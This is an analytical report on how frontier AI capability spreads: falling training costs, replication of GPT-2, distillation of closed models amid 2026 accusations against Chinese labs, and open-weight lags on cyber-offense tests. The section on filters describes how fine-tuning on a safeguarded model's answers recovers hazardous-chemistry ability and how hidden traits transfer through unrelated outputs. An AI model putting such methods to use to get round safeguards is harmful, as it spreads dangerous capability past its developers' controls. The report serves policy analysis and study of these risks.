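Meta is the clearest recent example of a company that had the chips and access to a published recipe and still fell short. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, far more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. Meta's engineers could also read DeepSeek's papers. Yet the Llama 4 models released in April 2025 disappointed many outside developers, and Meta postponed the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

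Meta then spent heavily on people. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its founder to lead a new laboratory. It also recruited researchers from rivals, reportedly giving some of them pay packages above $100 million. Meta would hardly have spent this much if published papers and plenty of chips were enough. Training seems to depend on tacit knowledge, as weapons design does. But the new staff may also have known techniques that their former employers could have written down but kept secret.

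Know-how doesn't help without suitable chips. DeepSeek, which published the R1 recipe, was presumably as well placed as anyone to repeat it. But in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had delayed R1's successor after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers who had worked at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and built one of the world's largest clusters. By February 2025 the company's Grok 3 model was competitive with the best available. A few cases like this one aren't enough to estimate how often such attempts succeed, especially since companies rarely announce that they tried to match the frontier and gave up.

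A published recipe is therefore most useful to developers who are already close to the frontier. It can save them months of experiments, and their staff can fill in whatever it leaves out. A large company or wealthy state that is new to the field benefits less at first, because it has to hire people and build extensive supporting software. For example, DeepSeek's system for running practice tasks handles hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once. Universities can use recipes to train small models and study how training works, but they can't afford to match the best closed models.

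A recipe is almost useless to a small group, which still can't pay for the training. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known equivalent of GPT-3 produced in the two years after it came from an AI company with more than $10 million or a partnership that included one. But he thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model once they had the weights. He estimated that running one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model of about the same size, for a day would cost $240.

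## How fast the cost of an equivalent model falls

The cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so a small group that can't afford to repeat a frontier training run today may be able to in a few years. How fast the cost falls determines how long withholding a model can keep its capability from someone who has to train an equivalent. Researchers agree that the cost is falling fast, but their central estimates of the yearly reduction from better methods range from about threefold to about sixtyfold.

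### Cheaper computation and better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. A developer turns money into arithmetic by buying or renting chips, and turns arithmetic into performance by running a training method. For an investment of i dollars,

performance = f_a( f_h(i) )

Here f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance a developer can get from that many operations. Chipmakers improve f_h, and researchers improve f_a.

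Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Over much the same period, the compute needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training to that accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years. The actual cost fell slightly faster, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

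More people can afford a given level of performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The improvements that make this possible also let the largest spenders get better performance for their money, which the paper calls the performance effect. A leading company can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while each ability it reaches becomes cheap for everyone else.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

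The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard collections of English text. They began with a known relationship between a model's loss L, its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

L = a / N^α + b / D^β

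The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They then let every weight and token count for more each year, and looked for the rate of increase that best explained the results. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, each year, which people usually round to three.

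This figure covers only the first stage of training. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on some of these estimates, reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Old tests become too easy within a year or two, so they put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale:

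score = σ( s · (capability − difficulty) )

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and s says how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers then related capability to training compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + q

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and q measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models gave an estimate of 0.168 for k, and q was found to rise by 0.297 a year among leading models. A year of better methods and data therefore improved models as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

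Everything here depends on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20. Across the three families, plausible values of k range from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels on an index that averages ten common tests, he listed the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any earlier one, and fitted a trend line to their training compute. On the median line, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. When he averaged the lines, weighting each by how much he trusted it, the fall was 57-fold a year, which he rounded to 60.

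Some of the lines show implausible rates. At one level the compute fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, because the line started with xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, about a week later. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. That works out to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

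A commenter on Scher's post objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient training. Scher removed both models and still got 16 for the median and 44 for the weighted average, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Two other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may have trained on material that resembles the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to running the model.

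Scher and the commenter ended up with fairly close estimates. Scher's overall estimate was that the cost falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. The commenter's forecast for one level of the index implied a fall by a factor of about 13 over the year to September 2026, though the commenter expected this to overstate real progress. Such forecasts are hard to score because developers often don't say how much compute they used.

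Epoch AI's best guess is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This estimate includes the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate left out. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies a gain of only 2 to 5 times a year, but it is a single comparison on a test where good models have little room left to improve.

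### Why matching a result is cheaper than reaching it first

Unlike the low estimates, the high ones measure what Scher calls catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after somebody has first reached it. Setting a new record is harder, and Scher's data don't imply that a leading company's methods improve 60-fold a year.

A follower knows from the leader's model that the capability can be reached. The leader has to find out which ideas work at a size nobody has tried before, and may use extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for example, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released five months earlier.

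A follower can also use existing models to write or select training data, or can distill one of them directly. Estimates of training compute usually count only the compute used to train the new model, so part of the measured saving is compute that someone else spent on the earlier models.

Followers can't distill a model that no outsider can query, though they can still distill others of similar quality. The cost of matching a withheld model may therefore fall more slowly than the rate measured on publicly available models. Scher deliberately includes distilled models because followers can normally use distillation, while Ho, Denain and colleagues try to exclude them from their main estimate.

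Better data probably explains much of the progress. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would imply a millionfold gain between them. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Developers have also replaced loosely filtered web pages with carefully chosen and often machine-written text, spending billions of dollars on it.

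### How long a limited budget keeps someone out

Suppose a model cost C to train, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, matching it costs C / g^t. Someone with a budget of B can afford this once C / g^t = B, which means g^t = C/B. Taking logarithms gives the protected period against that person, if training is their only route:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final run cost $490 million, so C/B is 100 for a group with $4.9 million. The table gives the protected period for this ratio and two others.

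| Cost divided by budget | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

Because estimates of g differ, the protected period for the group with $4.9 million could be more than four years (the 2024 estimate), two years (Epoch AI's best guess of 10) or about 13 months (Scher's highest estimate). A company that spends ten times as much on its model gains only 2.1 more years of protection at g = 3 and less than seven more months at g = 60.

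These rates include only better methods and data. If chips also keep getting 1.4 times cheaper per operation each year, a rate of 3 becomes about 4.2, and the 4.2 years fall to 3.2. The outsider's budget may grow too. If it grows by a factor of h a year, the formula becomes

T = ln(C/B) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

At g = 3, a group whose budget doubles every year will catch up as fast as a group with a fixed budget would at g = 6.

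A small group may see slower progress than these averages, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the total gain would be more than 20,000-fold. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so this is a very long extrapolation.

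Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that for someone who always has 10¹⁸ operations to use, training efficiency has doubled about every 13 months rather than every eight. If efficiency grows at that rate, 1.9 times a year, a group with a hundredth of a model's training budget would need about seven years to match the model. Most of the gain at that size came from the change from LSTMs to transformers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues similarly warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one. The group in the table has a budget of millions of dollars, which buys far more than 10¹⁸ operations, so the same doubt applies to it less strongly.

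The formula also leaves out obstacles other than money and differences in skill between teams. For GPT-3, Cottier found that an inexperienced team needs several times the budget of an expert one. The matching model may do worse than its test scores suggest, because developers can train for well-known tests.

The largest omission is that somebody richer may publish an equivalent model first. Suppose g is 6 and a company with half the original budget wants to match the model. It can afford to do so after ln(2)/ln(6) = 0.39 years, a little under five months. If it then publishes the weights, a group with a hundredth of the original budget gets an equivalent model at the same time, instead of after 2.6 years. The measured lag of open-weight models therefore matters more to most outsiders than their own budget.

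### GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2 is old enough to be a test case for how fast the cost of an equivalent model falls. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only a small version. *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2* attributes this to concern that people could use the full model to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the largest, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

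Two master's students at Brown University had already published a replica in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience in language modelling. The students adapted the code of Grover, another large text generator, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI hadn't released its training text, so they rebuilt it from the published description, collecting the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes and removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and very short documents. They tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers about missing details, without success. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most collections.

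They estimated the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to copy. They overstated how easy it was to copy when they said an overwhelming number of people could do what they had done. Few people had $50,000 of computing to spare, and *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another outsider's attempt in 2019, describes many undocumented problems with Google's chips that took trial and error to solve. But one successful team willing to publish its weights was enough to undermine OpenAI's strategy.

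Most later cost figures come from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who publishes simple training code. In July 2024 he reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100 chips for $672, according to the title of his write-up, listed in Gwern Branwen's *'experience curve' directory*. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a roughly 8,000-line program that trains a small chatbot. Willison (2025) reported that about 12 hours of training with nanochat, on a machine that rents for around $24 an hour, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2.

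By the end of January 2026, a run of just over three hours was enough to match GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI trained the original for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At the list price of $8 per chip per hour, that comes to about $43,000. In March a contributor to nanochat cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to different training text, which supports the view that better data accounts for much of the progress. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* later reported 1.65 hours. It gives the cost as $48, but at $24 an hour the run would cost about $40.

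| Date | Who trained it | Chips and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2019 | OpenAI | 32 TPU v3, 168 hours | $43,000 at list price |
| August 2019 | Two students at Brown | Donated by Google | $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Karpathy | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | 8 H100s, 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat contributor | 8 H100s, 2.02 hours | $48 |
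| Later in 2026 | nanochat record | 8 H100s, 1.65 hours | $40 |

Karpathy calculated that the cost fell by a factor of about 600 from February 2019 to January 2026, or 2.5 per year. That is slower than any of the estimates above for leading models, even though it includes the gains from cheaper chips. For someone who had $73 in 2019, the formula gives a wait of 5.8 years at g = 3 and 3.6 years at g = 6. The actual wait for a $73 run was seven years.

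Part of the explanation may be that GPT-2 is a small model. Forethought's rate of 1.9 times a year, multiplied by 1.4 for cheaper chips, gives about 2.7, close to the actual rate. The match is partly luck, since GPT-2 was already a transformer and couldn't gain from the switch away from LSTMs. People also had little reason to look for cheaper ways to train GPT-2 once they could download it for free. When Karpathy and others worked on it, the cost fell about ninefold between July 2024 and January 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. The comparison is rough because their tests for matching GPT-2 may have differed.

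The formula gives a protected period of zero for someone who could have paid $43,000 in February 2019. In fact, a replica took several months to appear because the students had to collect the data, adapt the code and arrange the computing. Someone with $73 had to wait only the same several months, since the students published their weights for anyone to download.

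## Copying a model's capability from its outputs

Developers who buy access to another company's closed model can train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Researchers call the model that produces the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The student may gain some of the teacher's abilities even though the teacher's weights stay secret.

### How a student learns from a teacher

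Ordinary text shows a model only which token a writer happened to use next. A teacher can supply its probability for every token that might have come next, which is much more informative. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the modern version of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In its simplest form, the student learns by reducing

L = − Σ p(x) · ln q(x)

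Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Hinton and his colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test pictures, and a small one trained in the usual way made 146. When the small network also learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training set. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. Presumably it had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

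Companies that sell access to a model usually show customers its text but not the full list of probabilities. That text is a random sample from the teacher's distribution p, so the average of −ln q(x) over many samples approaches the same L. A student can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but more slowly. Estimating a probability of 30 per cent to within about one percentage point takes roughly 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01² = 2,100 samples, whereas displaying the teacher's probabilities would give the number directly.

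A model's outputs can also supply the parts of a training recipe that developers tend not to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude models to grade answers, which gives a reward for reinforcement learning, and to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. Anthropic also calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

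### How much gets through

Early attempts to copy chatbots this way mostly copied their style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed that the gap in ability had barely closed, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. A model trained on a confident, well-organised answer about one medicine learns to write that way, but learns almost nothing about other medicines.

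Distillation worked much better once teachers wrote out their reasoning, because each example then showed a method as well as an answer. DeepSeek trained several existing smaller models on 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, about seven points below R1. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and it scored 47.0. The gap of about 26 points is good evidence that R1's outputs helped. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9, so R1's outputs did not make up for a weak starting model.

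Copying a capability can take very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 56.7, partly because the researchers also made it think for longer. A thousand worked examples can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have known most of what it needed. The examples probably taught it to reason at length with that knowledge.

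So distillation is far more useful to a developer that already has a strong model, and a distilled model can do well on a mathematics exam and still disappoint elsewhere. A State Department cable of April 2026, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, similarly said that Chinese models seem comparable on selected tests but don't match the original's full performance. The controlled studies support this for small student models, but none shows how much a laboratory near the frontier would gain.

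### Accusations and replies in 2026

In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony that April. On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

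These conversations are numerous, but they contain little text by the standards of model training. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, MiniMax's share would be 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. That is too little to teach a model most of what it knows. But the AIME experiments used far fewer examples, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be useful in the later stages of training.

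On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the heads of federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, an advanced Anthropic model, to develop K3.

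The day before, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, had denied online claims that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to new architecture. Moonshot also rejected the official accusations, according to a CNN report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

The public evidence that Moonshot AI distilled Claude is suggestive but thin. Users circulated a screenshot in which Moonshot's new model called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that the training data included Claude's writing, but that writing could have come from the internet, where it is common. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports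 researchers' objections that nobody had produced evidence of distillation. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised the release of K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

The timing also limits what Fable could have contributed. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before K3 appeared, and the American government had it withdrawn soon afterwards. Moonshot had probably finished most of K3's training by then, although it could have used Fable's answers in the last stages.

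On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), in which they accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. They said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data this way.

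At least one detail in the advisory can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after that period, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 several times, so the agencies may have had a later version in mind. The mistake is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the list, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

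The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. NDTV Profit's *China 'Willing' To Hold AI Talks With US Despite Row Over Models* reports that the six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

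Few people dispute that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found many open descriptions of the practice. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. People disagree about how much the practice matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering, data and model design.

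The second view fits the experiments better. A developer can get a large improvement from a teacher model's answers, but only if it already has a strong model, and training that model takes chips, data and skill. The official could still be right about the last few points on a test, which determine whether a model looks as good as its American rivals.

### What governments have done

Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he was considering sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of 15 October, the government had not blacklisted any of the accused companies over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

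Congress had not passed a law either. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to adopt the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported in *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* that another bill, introduced on 26 October, would have NIST define distillation attacks and help companies write voluntary standards for stopping them.

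On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a ban might reduce what a company can earn from a distilled model, but it would not delay the development of an equivalent model or stop people elsewhere from downloading it.

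Diplomacy has achieved little so far. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments.

Companies can act on their own, but some defences also make the product worse. The three agencies advise American developers to share information about suspicious customers and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who then unknowingly pays for a worse answer. Zhou reports that Anthropic added further technical safeguards in October.

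### Whether filters keep dangerous abilities out

A developer can let customers use a model for ordinary programming while a separate program, called a classifier, blocks requests for help with serious cyberattacks. People who distill such a model would collect many examples of good programming and few of attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why K3 did well on general tests but poorly on attacking software. This hypothesis is based on one model's scores and assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude.

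The hypothesis is in some tension with a common warning about distillation. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. The law and policy journal Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can leave a model with substantial abilities and weaker limits on their use. If filters kept the dangerous abilities out of the outputs, losing the safeguards would be less worrying.

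Experiments suggest that filters probably prevent some, but not all, of a dangerous ability from being copied. Hinton's student learned to recognise a digit it had never seen, but it was trained on its teacher's full probabilities, which customers of a closed model don't usually get. Jackson Kaunismaa and colleagues ran a closer test in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026). They trained open-weight models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions, then measured the models' ability at hazardous chemistry. The training closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the original open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. The share grew with a stronger teacher and more examples, so someone with more data might recover more.

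*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, found that a teacher model can pass on traits that do not appear in its answers. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those numbers then became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. But this generally failed when teacher and student had different starting weights. Rival companies' models have different starting weights, so Claude is unlikely to have passed anything to K3 this way.

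Later events count somewhat against the hypothesis. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The three agencies had also accused Zhipu of distilling American models. If it did, either enough ability got past the filters or Zhipu trained its model to attack software in some other way. Filters on American models would then have delayed this capability by months at most.

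### Selling access while guarding the file

A company that sells access to a model passes on some of the model's capability, through its answers, to anyone who pays. Bomb designs and uranium that are locked away give outsiders nothing they could use to reproduce them. The nearest nuclear parallel is the Nth Country Experiment, in which weapons designers passed on some of what they knew by answering questions.

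The delay before a company sells access therefore affects how long its capability stays protected. Let a be the time between the model's creation and the first outside queries, and d the time a rival then needs to collect answers and train on them. The time for the distillation route is

T(distillation) = a + d

Suppose d is four months and the rival would need twelve months to match the model without its answers. If the company starts selling at once, the capability is protected for four months, however well the company guards the weights. If it waits eight months, the capability is protected for twelve, and waiting longer adds no protection. The rival may start collecting answers almost immediately. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

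Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people sometimes overstate how much distillation weakens the case for guarding weights. Even if DeepSeek did distill o1 to make R1, he says, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects that some attackers will still want the actual weights.

He is right about attackers who can't train a strong model themselves. Stealing the weights gives an attacker every ability in them, including those that filters keep from users. Distillation copies part of the capability, and the distiller must already have a good model and the means to train it further. But if the distiller publishes its own weights, people who have neither a good model nor the means to train one can download the result.

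## How long closed models have stayed ahead of downloadable ones

Researchers can estimate how long people wait for a downloadable equivalent by comparing when closed and open-weight models reached the same test score. Recent estimates mostly fall between two and ten months. They differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

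### How to measure a lag

Suppose an open-weight model scores S on some test. Let D be the day its developer published the weights, and T(S) the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T(S)

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, and doesn't directly measure its nine-point gap with the best one.

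Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He named the matching closed model for the last two models below. The other matches can be identified from release dates.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model it matched |
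|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

The choice of start and end dates matters when the lags are this short. Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July but published the weights on 27 July, so using the earlier date would cut its lag from 95 days to 84.

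The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. Lags measured at release are therefore lower than the average over all days. If K3.1 Pro remains the best open model for 100 days, its lag over that time will average about 114 days.

### When two scores count as a match

Raschka counts a closed model as matching an open one if its score is at least as high. But test scores are uncertain, so a model that trails by half a point may be just as good.

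Epoch AI allows for this in its May 2026 estimate. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues did. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It judged significance by resampling its test scores at random many times, leaving some out and repeating others, and recalculating every model's ECI each time. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

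Open models lagged closed ones by four months on average. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

The two rules can give different lags for the same model. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, an ECI of 151.6. That is above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the strict rule. But the plausible ranges for the two models overlap a lot, from 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and from 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The 5 per cent rule therefore probably counts them as equal, which shortens the lag.

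The looser rule counts doubtful cases as matches, so it makes sense for a government that wants to know whether a dangerous ability might already be available to download. But poor data also produce matches. If Epoch AI had fewer test results, fewer differences would be statistically significant and the measured lag would shrink, even though the models were the same.

The gap in points suggests that four months is somewhat low. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

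### Lags in attacking software

General indexes average over many abilities, but people who want to withhold weights usually worry about only a few. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for skill at attacking computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

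AISI used 70 tasks from its full set of 96, so that it could compare new results with old ones. They cover skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
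| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, which has only eight tasks.

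The seven-month figure comes from AISI's simulations of multi-step attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model of similar age. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked a particular skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

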